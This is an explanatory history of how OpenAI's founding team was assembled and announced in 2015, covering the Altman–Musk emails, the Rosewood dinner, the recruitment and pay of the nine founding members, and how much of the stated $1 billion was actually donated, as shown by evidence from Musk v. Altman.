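# How OpenAI's founding team was assembled and announced in 2015

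## The plan, the Rosewood dinner and the two accounts of the founding

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders planned it between May and December 2015 and announced it on 11 December, with nine staff, two co-chairs (Sam Altman and Elon Musk) and $1 billion in stated funding commitments. The founders hoped to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, which researchers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), and to do so for everyone's benefit.

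By the spring of 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and its founders were facing each other in a federal court in Oakland. Musk, who had left the board in 2018, accused Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business. They replied that he had wanted to control it himself. Most of the dispute concerns 2017 and after, but it has extended to the events of 2015, and the founders now disagree about whose idea OpenAI was and who did the work. The lawsuit, Musk v. Altman, has also put many of their private emails on the public record, so readers can compare what the founders say now with what they wrote then.

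### The founders and Google in early 2015

Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley firm that invests in young startups and trains their founders. Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Brockman was chief technology officer of Stripe, a payments company, and would hold the same title at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the only professional AI researcher of the four, was a research scientist at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI, involves training large artificial neural networks on data. At the launch, Fortune (2015) named Sutskever as the laboratory's research director.

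Since 2014, Google had also owned DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Musk and Altman worried that if a single company reached AGI first, its owners would hold a power that nobody else could check, and everyone outside would have to take their word on safety.

Musk had already tried to influence Google. According to the timeline in R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), Google's co-founder Larry Page agreed to a "safety council" with Musk as a member. It met once, at SpaceX, with Page, Hassabis, Google's Eric Schmidt and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Musk decided the council was "basically bullshit", began hosting his own dinners on AI safety, and approached President Obama for a one-on-one meeting in May 2015. He still feared DeepMind after OpenAI was founded. In February 2016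 he told his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and a few days later he wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

### The emails of May and June

Altman emailed Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails released through the court case and by OpenAI. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and thought they could get many of the top fifty or so people in the field. Some kind of nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". The project would obey and actively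 support regulation.

The proposal depends on its first premise, that nobody can stop the development of AI. If that is true, people can only influence who develops it first, and a well-meaning competitor looks like a safety measure. Altman did not consider whether another well-funded competitor might make everybody go faster. Musk answered two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation."

In the next published message, sent a month later on 24 June, Altman gave Musk a five-point plan. The mission was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", by which he meant a future where power is spread widely, which seemed safest to him. Safety was to be "a first-class requirement". The lab would start with 7 to 10 people in a spare YC building in Mountain View.

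Altman proposed a five-person governance group: himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that required when it was unclear. Altman did not say how they would settle a disagreement, who would replace them or who could overrule them. He did want some separation of powers, and thought whoever ran the team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". Little of the plan lasted the year, and by 20 November he was proposing a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, with two outsiders to follow.

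The pay scheme was more original. Researchers would receive a competitive salary plus equity from YC, effectively a small share in the startups it funds. Their upside could be large but would be "uncorrelated to what they build", so a researcher who made a valuable discovery would gain nothing by rushing it to market or keeping it from the public. Altman thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest. This was a change from May, when he had tied the large payout to the project's success.

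Altman asked Musk to join the governing group and, ideally, to come by about once a month to talk with the researchers. If Musk had no time for that, Altman said, his public support would still help with recruiting. Altman also suggested holding back a letter on AI regulation until the laboratory was under way, and offered to leave Musk's name off it. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all."

The Decoder reported that Musk's lawyers cited this email exchange with Altman as evidence of a founding agreement to develop AGI as open source and make it publicly available. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) used the same email as evidence against such an agreement, because Altman had proposed only "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". OpenAI has the better reading on openness, since Altman plainly left that question for later. The wording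 does help Musk on ownership, because Altman offered a foundation that would own the technology and Musk accepted, though neither man wrote anything about how long that arrangement would last.

Musk also probably did not mean his reply as agreement to every detail. In November he objected to the pay scheme he had accepted in June, because YC stock alongside a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He suggested an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit instead.

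### The dinner at the Rosewood

The dinner took place some weeks after the plan. Altman wrote in *Greg*, a blog post praising Brockman, that he "organized a group dinner early on," and none of the other accounts contradicts him. A New York Times article, reprinted by World Trade Scanner as *Ego, Fear and Money*, places the dinner in a private room at the Rosewood, a hotel in Menlo Park near the venture capital offices of Sand Hill Road.

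Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever were certainly at the dinner. There were other guests, but the accounts don't name them. In his 2017 post *#define CTO OpenAI*, Brockman mentioned "a handful of others", the newspaper article has "several researchers", and OpenAI's lawyers wrote "among others".

Brockman came to the project after Patrick Collison, Stripe's co-founder, sent him to Altman for advice, rather hoping that Altman would talk him out of leaving Stripe. Brockman had been running a weekly reading group there on the long-term future of AI, and by 2015 he wanted to leave and start something. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that Altman took about three minutes to see that he would leave. Brockman then said he was thinking of doing something in AI, and Altman said that he was too.

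OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the discussion at the dinner centred on whether a new AGI project could become and remain competitive with DeepMind. Brockman remembered that everyone arrived with their own ideas, but that "Elon and Sam had a crisp vision" of safe AI in a project dedicated to benefiting humanity. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since Musk and Altman had a purpose and an outline by then but needed to hear from people who knew the field whether a newcomer had any chance against Google.

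Altman drove Brockman home to San Francisco afterwards. By Altman's account, Brockman asked questions for the first half of the drive, said he was in, and planned logistics for the rest. This is the earliest commitment to full-time work on OpenAI in any of these accounts. Brockman described his reaction more modestly, writing that he "wanted to contribute however [he] could." He wrote that he and Altman then started rallying a team.

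The date of the dinner is uncertain. People often give it as July, the month in OpenAI's counterclaims, but Brockman wrote August in his blog post. The dates differ even though the lawyers who signed the counterclaims also represented Brockman, who was a defendant in the case. He wrote his post two years after the dinner, while the lawyers filed almost ten years after it, but they could presumably consult calendars and emails that he had no reason to look up for a blog post. The newspaper article places the dinner a few weeks after a party "that summer", after which Musk and Page stopped speaking, and this fits either month. Without a dated invitation, there is no good way to choose between them.

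More importantly, both dates fall after 24 June. Brockman called OpenAI in August 2015 "just an idea articulated over a dinner". That may have been true for him, but Altman and Musk had by then already discussed a mission, a headcount, a building and a pay scheme.

### What the lawsuit can and cannot establish

Nearly all of this evidence comes through the two sides of a lawsuit. Musk sued in 2024, first in a California state court and then in federal court. His lawyers made the June plan public with the first suit, but the copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* blacks out three of the five proposed governors, Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz, whose names appear only in later releases. OpenAI published its own selection under the headline *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, and almost certainly chose the emails to support that claim. An authentic email is excellent evidence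 of what its writer told its reader that day, but the lack of an email on some point proves very little, because the founders also talked in person and by phone, and neither side had any reason to publish what hurt it.

The lawyers' own prose requires even more caution. In its counterclaims, OpenAI dates Altman's proposal of a laboratory to "creat[e] the first general AI" to May 2015, but he wrote those words on 24 June. The slip is harmless, but it merges two emails separated by a month of unrecorded conversation. The testimony of Musk, Altman and Brockman has a different weakness, because they gave it more than ten years after the events, with enormous sums at stake and after a decade of retelling the story.

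The verdict does not help to choose between the stories. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in January 2026 after finding the evidence unclear on whether Musk attached conditions to his gifts. On 18 May, after three weeks of trial, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. According to The Decoder (2026), the jury answered only questions about the statute of limitations on the verdict form, so it did not decide what the founders promised one another or who had the idea for OpenAI.

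Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge expected the appeal to be difficult, because when time ran out is a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. It is unclear from press coverage whether Musk has filed the appeal, and there appears to have been no ruling on one by early December 2026. His competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending. In July, Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, described an order that could lead the court to consider them.

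### Musk's account

Musk testified that OpenAI came about essentially because of a conversation with Larry Page. The two had argued about the risks of AI, and Page called him a "specieist" for putting the survival of humanity above that of AI. OpenAI was meant to counter Google, which Musk told the court had all the money, computers and talent at the time. "There was no counterbalance," he said in testimony reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026).

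A good deal of evidence supports Musk's account of the motive for founding OpenAI. His failed safety council and his alarm about Google both came before Altman's first email. He also gave the same explanation long before his lawsuit. In April 2016, he answered a reporter's query through an aide, writing that the power of AI should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person", and adding, "That is why we created OpenAI." His concerns also help explain why Altman wrote to him about a plan to beat Google to AGI.

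The quarrel with Page is less certain as a cause. R&D World dates it only to about 2015. If it happened that summer, around the time of the party after which the two men stopped speaking, it came after Altman's email of 25 May and cannot have prompted it, though it may well have strengthened Musk's interest, which was lukewarm in his first reply. Fortune (2023) gives a different account of how the friendship ended, attributing the break largely to the battle to recruit Sutskever from Google, which was settled only in December 2015. If the two men had already stopped speaking before the Rosewood dinner, that battle could have done little further damage to their friendship. Musk's account doesn't depend on the quarrel, though, because he already had enough other reasons to fear Google.

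OpenAI does not dispute that Google was the target. Its lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk ultimately cared about winning the AI race with Google and was never concerned about OpenAI's nonprofit status. The two sides disagree about what Musk's rivalry with Google implied. In Musk's account, a counterweight to a profit-driven company had to be a charity, or at least a charity in charge of any business attached to it. In OpenAI's account, he wanted a counterweight that could win and was flexible about its legal form. Musk's preference in November 2015 for an ordinary corporation beside the nonprofit somewhat weakens his account, although it does not show that he would have let the corporation take over.

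### OpenAI's account

In the counterclaims, OpenAI's leaders emphasise their own initiative and work. They say that Altman discussed the laboratory with Brockman before proposing it to Musk, who "expressed support", and that Altman called the dinner. He and Brockman then decided to go ahead and recruited the team, and by November they and Sutskever had made their offers. According to the counterclaims, Musk asked for a larger role only after meeting the prospective staff, and on condition that the laboratory not operate under YC.

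The emails support much of this. Altman made the first known proposal. The nonprofit was also his idea, according to Brockman in the Stratechery interview, and it appears in the email of 25 May. In June, Altman proposed that Musk serve as a governor and visit monthly. He credited Brockman with the daily work: "OpenAI wouldn't have happened without Greg." While he and Musk were busy with their day jobs, Altman wrote, Brockman made the offers, organised the offsites, answered email in about five minutes on average and let everyone work out of his apartment. Altman wrote this as advice to startup founders about what makes a good co-founder, and he had no obvious motive to play down his own part.

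Less evidence supports Brockman's part in originating the idea. Altman did not mention him in either email to Musk, and Brockman has not said when he and Altman talked. In 2017, when Musk was still on the board and no lawsuit was in prospect, Brockman credited the vision to "Elon and Sam" together. Musk's share in the plan is also hard to measure. When Altman wrote to him on the morning of 24 June, he referred to "the regulation letter" as something they both already knew about. The two had evidently been talking, so some of the ideas in Altman's email may have been Musk's, though no published email settles whether they were.

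Musk's influence is clear from November onward. He insisted that the laboratory be independent of YC, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever agreed. He told Brockman to announce a far larger sum than the $100 million then in the draft, and he sent Altman his own wording for the opening of the launch post. But by then those three had already made offers to the founding team.

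## Who recruited the researchers, and what they gave up

Several of the people who received offers from Altman, Brockman and Sutskever in the autumn of 2015 could have earned far more elsewhere, and claims differ about who persuaded them to accept. Altman wrote of Brockman, "He recruited the founding team." Musk's claim rests on the recruitment of Sutskever, whom he has called the "linchpin for OpenAI being successful". According to *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023), Musk played a big role in persuading him. Altman has claimed little credit for himself, though the emails show that he did a good deal.

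These claims conflict less than they seem to, because recruiting involved several jobs. Somebody had to find the researchers, and somebody had to persuade them to join. Somebody with money or a well-known name also had to convince them that a laboratory with no track record would still exist in a few years.

### The nine founding members

OpenAI (2015) listed nine founding members in its launch post. Besides Sutskever and Brockman, they were Wojciech Zaremba, John Schulman, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, Pamela Vagata, Vicki Cheung and Trevor Blackwell. The post gave a previous job only for Brockman, who had worked at Stripe.

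Karpathy (Stanford), Kingma (Amsterdam), Schulman (Berkeley) and Zaremba (New York University) were young researchers who were finishing their doctorates or had just done so. Blackwell, a roboticist, had co-founded YC. Cheung had been an early engineer at the language-learning company Duolingo, and Vagata was an engineer at Facebook. Sutskever therefore seems to have been the only one of the nine who left a permanent job at Google. OpenAI was mostly hiring people Google would have liked to hire, which is easier than persuading Google's employees to leave.

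The founders had drawn up nearly the same list three weeks earlier. On 22 November Brockman sent Musk a link to a draft of the launch post, YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, which has all nine names and a tenth, Keith Adams, who is missing from the published post. The published emails don't show whether he turned the offer down or the founders changed their minds. He is the clearest case of someone they expected to have on the founding team who was not on it at the launch.

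The draft is good evidence of who chose the team, because Brockman sent it before Musk had asked for a larger funding figure or commented on the pay. It is weaker evidence of who had agreed to join, because it names Sutskever as research director even though he did not give his final answer until 11 December. Musk could still have influenced some of these people's decisions in the three weeks between the draft and the launch.

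### The search and the offsite

Brockman was not an AI researcher. He told Stratechery that he knew one person in the field, asked for introductions, and "just kept getting reintroduced to a bunch of my smartest friends from college." He took this as a strong sign that something real was happening in deep learning. These introductions also gave him the beginnings of a network before he left Stripe.

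According to Altman, Brockman planned every detail of an interview, researched each candidate's background thoroughly and sent "thoughtful and persistent followups". Altman also coached Brockman, once telling him that he wasn't communicating a bold enough vision for the organisation, and suggested that Brockman lead it jointly with Sutskever.

Brockman wrote that after the Rosewood dinner he and Altman lacked "an AI technical visionary". Neither had done research in the field, and a good researcher choosing a laboratory will want to know whose judgement will guide the work. Sutskever took on that role, and by November, according to OpenAI, he was making offers alongside Altman and Brockman. Google still had a chance of keeping him at the time.

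The group also spent time together before the launch. At the trial, Brockman said the people in the car enjoyed each other's company so much that they didn't notice a 90-minute traffic jam. The trip was probably the offsite in Napa, the wine region north of San Francisco, which he has also described on the podcast The Knowledge Project. The story suggests that the candidates got along, which matters when there are no results to show yet, but it leaves out who had invited them and what changed their minds.

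The same testimony described Altman as being around much more often than Musk, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026). Lopatto (2026) wrote that Brockman's long account of the setup put Altman and Sutskever at the center and involved Musk only tangentially. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the same point to Brockman in cross-examination and added that Musk's money was key. Brockman objected to the summary.

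Brockman was a defendant worth about $30 billion, so he had a strong motive to play down Musk's role. But his account of who was present fits the emails reasonably well. In November, after what he called a "great call with Greg", Musk wrote to Altman that he was "super impressed with everyone so far", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). This suggests that Musk was still getting to know the team and had not found its members himself.

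### The first offer letters

YC Research, Y Combinator's nonprofit arm, issued the first offers. The offer template that Brockman sent Musk on 22 November gave a salary of $175,000. A separate letter promised each researcher 0.25% of every YC batch (a group of startups admitted together) that they were present for. This was formally payment for advising YC, but in practice it was the pay scheme Altman had proposed in June.

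The rest of the offer was ordinary for a technology company: health insurance, paid parental leave, help with visas, and unlimited holiday, with four weeks recommended. Brockman asked the recipients to "forgive any bumpiness", since these were the first official offers he and his colleagues had made.

At this stage, much of the offer's credibility came from YC. It was an established organisation that could sign an employment letter, and its startups gave the stock some value whether or not the laboratory succeeded. Altman brought YC's support, which was a larger contribution than he credited himself with in his post about Brockman. There he describes his own part as mostly a dinner, a drive home and some advice.

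Musk then offered what YC could not. He offered the laboratory Tesla's sensor data, which he described as "several orders of magnitude greater than any other company" had, and was willing to let staff take stock in SpaceX. He also lent the laboratory his name. The November draft lists him only as a donor and as one of four advisers, with Altman, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Alan Kay. That month Musk decided that he had to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement", and by the launch he was co-chair. In the same weeks, he promised to cover any shortfall in a $1 billion commitment. By December there was much less reason to doubt that the laboratory would last than there had been in early November, mostly because of Musk.

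Musk also told Brockman to change the pay scheme by making the default a cash bonus, paid out over time, with the option of converting it into YC or possibly SpaceX stock. By then Brockman was already using the old template for the founding team. OpenAI offered something close to Musk's version to the people it tried to hire in early 2016.

### Sutskever's decision

Fortune credited Musk with persuading Sutskever to join OpenAI rather than stay at Google. But Sutskever testified on 11 May 2026 that his recruitment was "a big team effort" by Musk, Brockman, Altman and others, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). He also said that at the time he viewed Musk as one of the most capable chief executives in the world.

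Sutskever is the best source on why he joined OpenAI, and his loyalties at the trial were mixed. He still held a large stake in the company, but Musk was not suing him, and he had voted to fire Altman in 2023. In his answer, he credited Musk with a real part in his decision to join, but not with winning him over.

Musk's money made the laboratory credible, but his involvement also worried Sutskever. On 21 November 2015, three weeks before he committed himself, Sutskever texted Brockman that Musk might spend half a day a week with them, and that he feared the work environment could "become very stressful". In the same texts, which OpenAI's lawyers put in evidence, he added that since Musk would be "bankrolling it, itll be hard to stop it".

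Google, meanwhile, was trying to keep Sutskever. He testified that it had offered him $6 million a year, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026), a blog report on the trial. The report describes the offer as one to work for DeepMind, but Sutskever was at Google Brain, so either Google proposed a move or the blog confused the two groups. He was recalling the figure more than ten years later. An email that Brockman wrote in February 2016 supports the claim that Google made a large offer, but doesn't give the amount. Brockman was worried about what would happen if Google started "throwing around the numbers they threw at Ilya" to keep another researcher.

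Whether Ilya Sutskever would join was still unsettled on the day of the launch. That morning Musk asked Altman, "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?" He offered to personally call anyone who seemed uncertain, and said this was his "absolute top priority". The announcement was due at 1:30, and at 12:15 Altman replied, "yes committed committed. just gave his word."

The exchange, in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, supports crediting both men with recruiting Sutskever. Altman was following Sutskever's decision hour by hour, and Musk had to ask him for news. Musk's "too" may mean that he had already called Sutskever, or only that he was offering to call him, as Altman was doing. Either way, Musk was ready to persuade Sutskever himself, and he treated Sutskever's answer as the one that mattered most.

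### DeepMind's expected counteroffers

Altman had started that exchange at 11:30 by telling Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone in OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill the project. He wrote that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the machine learning conference then under way in Montreal. He asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the mission motivated them all, but that a raise would be a good signal that OpenAI would take care of them over time.

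This account comes only from OpenAI's side. Altman did not say who had told him, and he was describing offers that DeepMind had not yet made. The published correspondence contains no reply from DeepMind. DeepMind's researchers quite likely talked to OpenAI's recruits in Montreal, since laboratories recruit at conferences and Schulman had an offer from DeepMind at some point. It is harder to say whether DeepMind meant to destroy a rival or simply wanted to hire good people. Altman, with two hours to go before the announcement, was not inclined to assume the more charitable motive.

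By 12:35 he was reporting that "everyone feels great" and that people were saying "bring on the deepmind offers". Brockman later told Musk that OpenAI raised every founding salary by $100,000, the lower end of Altman's range, the day after the launch. It did this before anyone had to ask, and in return it requested "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers" from each person. Brockman did not mention a written agreement.

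Musk wrote to the staff at 4:41 p.m. on the day of the launch. He addressed the message to eight of the nine founding members, leaving out Zaremba, probably by mistake, since the launch post names him. Musk told them that organisations they knew well had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but that they had right on their side and he liked the odds.

Most of the email was about hiring. A company's output, he wrote, is "the vector sum of the people within it", meaning that talented people achieve something together only if they work toward the same goal. He asked everyone to think about who should join, and offered his help. He especially recommended people who had not finished their graduate or even undergraduate degrees but were "obviously brilliant", because it was better to have them join before they made a breakthrough. That was sound advice for a laboratory that could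 not match Google's pay, since people who have not yet made a breakthrough have fewer rival offers.

### What the researchers gave up

Brockman's email to Musk of 21 February 2016 gives a rough idea of how much the researchers gave up. By then each member of the founding team had a salary of $275,000 plus 0.25% in YC stock. Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI research group, but nothing in writing.

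Comparing the two requires putting a value on the stock. Brockman considered a $125,000 bonus equivalent to 0.12% in YC. If he measured both stakes on the same yearly basis, 0.25% was worth about $260,000, and Zaremba's total package was worth about $535,000. That was 43% of the Facebook figure, or about $715,000 a year less. His salary alone would have been 22% of the Facebook figure.

The result depends heavily on how one values stock that nobody can sell for years. Brockman assumed an eight-year wait and took off 20% for each year, which leaves about 17% of the final value. Without that discount, he wrote, the $125,000 became "more like $750k", and by the same reckoning a founding member's 0.25% would eventually be worth over $1.5 million for each year of work. A recruiter could honestly quote that number, and Brockman noted that it "sounds a lot more impressive". But Zaremba would have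 had to wait until the mid-2020s to collect the money, and he might never have received it.

Founding members could also switch permanently to the $125,000 bonus. By Brockman's own conversion, they would be taking cash worth about half the stock's estimated value. He did not know whether anyone had done this.

The same method works for the other people whose pay he listed.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | OpenAI's terms, per year |
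|---|---|---|
| Zaremba | About $1.25 million (Facebook, verbal offer) | About $535,000 |
| Schulman | $250,000 (DeepMind offer) | About $535,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000, of which $600,000 in stock (Google) | About $535,000 |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000, much of it in stock (Facebook) | $300,000, including a $125,000 bonus |

On these figures, Schulman gave up nothing in total pay. He thought he could easily negotiate DeepMind up to $300,000, but even OpenAI's original package was worth more on paper, at about $435,000 including stock. In cash alone, OpenAI's offer was lower until the December raise and roughly equal after it. Zaremba and certainly Sutskever took large pay cuts, but the emails do not show that everyone on the founding team did.

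In the email, Brockman listed Sutskever, Blackwell and himself under "special cases" and gave no figures for them, so it would be a mistake to compare Google's $6 million with the standard $275,000. Sutskever testified in 2026 that his OpenAI shares were worth $7 billion, but he could not have considered those shares in 2015 because OpenAI did not create its for-profit subsidiary until 2019.

Goodfellow and Tulloch were among the first people OpenAI pursued after the launch, and their decisions show how far the mission could make up for lower pay. Goodfellow, whom Brockman considered the best person at Google Brain, said money was not his main concern but he wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area. Brockman gave him the founding team's terms, and he joined in March. Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the large pay cut, and he stayed at Facebook. The other scientist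 Brockman most wanted was Alex Graves, but he saw no point in pursuing him because he considered him "a DeepMind loyalist". Brockman also thought OpenAI might have lost an intern because it offered $9,000 a month, while Facebook offered the same plus free housing.

"I don't yet feel comfortable making decisions here on my own," Brockman told Musk about these salaries. He asked whether to keep to the flat scale or make exceptions for the people he most wanted. Musk answered that night, "Let's go higher." He wrote that it would also be fine if OpenAI later had to revisit what it paid its existing staff.

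## The $1 billion commitment and the money that arrived

Musk could afford to be generous about salaries in February 2016 because OpenAI had announced $1 billion in funding commitments ten weeks earlier. In the launch post, OpenAI named nine donors: Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, YC's co-founder Jessica Livingston, the investor Peter Thiel, the cloud computing business Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research. "In total, these funders have committed $1 billion," Brockman and Sutskever wrote, adding that they planned to use only "a tiny fraction" of it over the next few years. The copy that the Future of Life Institute (2015) posted the same day has identical wording, so OpenAI has not softened the claim since.

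Readers could not tell from this how much each donor had committed, when the money was due, or whether anyone had signed anything. Much of the press treated the commitment as money already given. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, wrote that technology giants had "banded together to invest $1 billion", and later called the sum "donated". The Next Web described a company "with nearly $1 billion in funding", and Popular Science's *New 'OpenAI' Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* mentioned a "billion dollar seed". "Invest" and "seed" were also wrong because donors to a nonprofit get no stake in it.

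OpenAI's 2015 announcement attributed the $1 billion to all nine donors together. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), covering the trial, wrongly reported that OpenAI had announced that Musk himself would eventually give as much as $1 billion. Musk did promise to make up the difference, but in a private email.

### From $100 million to $1 billion

The founders began with a much smaller figure than $1 billion. In emails with Musk in October 2015, Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment by Musk and asked whether he could donate an additional $30 million over the next five years, according to Field's summary in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

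Altman probably meant that $100 million was the target for the whole laboratory and $30 million was Musk's share, or $6 million a year, though his words read literally as $130 million from Musk alone. OpenAI (2024), answering Musk's first lawsuit, wrote that Altman and Brockman had initially planned to raise $100 million in total. In the October email, Altman was also counting on other rich donors. He hoped to have Bill Gates "locked down next week", and he thought Mark Zuckerberg would probably decline because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. Neither Gates nor Zuckerberg was on the list of donors in December.

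Musk told Altman that he wanted to discuss governance before committing to an amount, because he was unwilling to fund a project that went in "what turns out to be the wrong direction", which he did not define. Tech Emails quotes the line in its index of the trial documents.

On 22 November the draft announcement still had the $100 million figure. Brockman sent it to Musk, who replied that evening, about an hour and a half later, copying Altman. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the reply. Musk wrote that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google or Facebook were spending. He thought they should say they were starting with a $1 billion funding commitment, and added: "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

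Musk chose the $1 billion figure for how it would sound, and he also offered to back it. OpenAI quoted his email in its 2024 statement but replaced "This is real" with an ellipsis. The omission is odd because those words are the best evidence that Musk meant the promise seriously.

The email also suggests that most of the $1 billion came from Musk's promise. Without it, the other donors would have had to increase their commitments roughly tenfold in the nineteen days before the launch. The published emails show no sign that they did, and Musk's wording allowed for him to fill the gap. If the others stayed near their original sums, he was guaranteeing about $900 million. In that case, the announcement that nine funders "have committed $1 billion" was accurate only if it counted Musk's open-ended promise, and the public and most of the recruits had no way of knowing this.

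### What Musk paid

On 25 February 2016, three days after Musk had agreed to higher salaries, Altman emailed him about OpenAI's financial needs. According to Tech Emails, he asked whether Musk could give $20 million a year for the next three years. The total of $60 million was 6% of the announced $1 billion. The yearly amount was about three times what Altman had probably asked of him in October.

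Musk started paying at that rate. According to Judge Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling, published on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, he gave approximately $38 million in all, including $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent from September 2016 to September 2020. Excluding rent, he gave about $25.3 million, or roughly five quarterly payments, so he kept to Altman's schedule for a little over a year.

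AP reported during the trial that Musk gave the $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, while the judge dated his last payment to 14 September 2020. The rent explains the difference, since May 2017 is a plausible date for the last quarterly payment but the total includes more than three further years of rent. *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle* reports Musk's testimony that he gave $5 million a quarter and about $3 million a year for the building, which fits the judge's figures.

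Musk has given higher figures. In March 2023 he posted that he had donated "~ $100M" to OpenAI. His lawyers put the total at about $44 million in the first lawsuit, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*. OpenAI replied within a week that it had raised "less than $45M from Elon". That is consistent with $38 million, but OpenAI most likely rounded up the $44 million from Musk's lawsuit.

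The $6 million gap between $44 million and $38 million seems to come from 2016 and 2017. In his later complaint, quoted by The Hans India, Musk claimed to have given over $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017, about $35 million in total. The judge found that he paid just under $10 million after he resigned from the board in February 2018, which leaves only a little over $28 million for the period before. The difference is somewhat more than one quarterly payment. His lawyers may have counted a payment he planned but then withheld, though neither side has said so in these documents. Gifts in kind are too small to explain the difference. Musk gave members of the team four Teslas, according to Lawler (2026) in *Here's how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up*, but these would have cost a few hundred thousand dollars at most.

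In its request for a ruling without a trial, OpenAI (2025) later argued that "Musk did not make any cash donations to OpenAI" because his money went through intermediaries. He first gave to YC.org, a charity that received donations for OpenAI while OpenAI waited for its own tax exemption. Later he gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction immediately but gives up legal ownership of the money, and can then only advise the fund on which charity should receive it.

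That could matter for whether Musk had a right to sue, but it is a poor way to determine who paid for the laboratory. The judge noted that no party had identified a case in which YC or the funds failed to pass on Musk's money when directed, and denied OpenAI's request. OpenAI itself had described the money as raised "from Elon" a year and a half earlier.

### The other donors

OpenAI's tax filings show about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, according to the same motion. That is an average of less than $27 million a year, and the total is 13.3% of the $1 billion the founders had announced. Musk contributed $38 million, or 29% of the total.

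Other people and organisations gave the remaining $95 million or so, consistent with OpenAI's 2024 statement that it had raised "more than $90M from other donors". The filings cover every contributor, including any who joined after the launch, so the nine original donors may together have given less than 13.3% of the $1 billion.

Individual contributions are much harder to establish. In 2024 OpenAI combined all the other donors' contributions into a single figure, and the breakdown is redacted in the public version of its 2025 motion. Neither document gives an amount, in cash or services, for Altman, Hoffman, Livingston, Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys or YC Research. Hoffman clearly gave a substantial amount, because OpenAI credits him with covering salaries and operations when Musk withheld money in 2017. Some of Musk's money reached OpenAI through a YC charity, so a payment from YC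 would not necessarily be YC's own money.

Brockman is the exception, because he said under oath whether he had donated. Musk's lawyer showed him a 2015 email in which he had promised $100,000 to draw in other donors from Silicon Valley. "I did not end up donating, that's true," Brockman said, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026). The sum was one ten-thousandth of the announced total, too small to affect the laboratory's budget. But after making the pledge, he put his name to an announcement that listed "Greg" among nine donors who "are donating".

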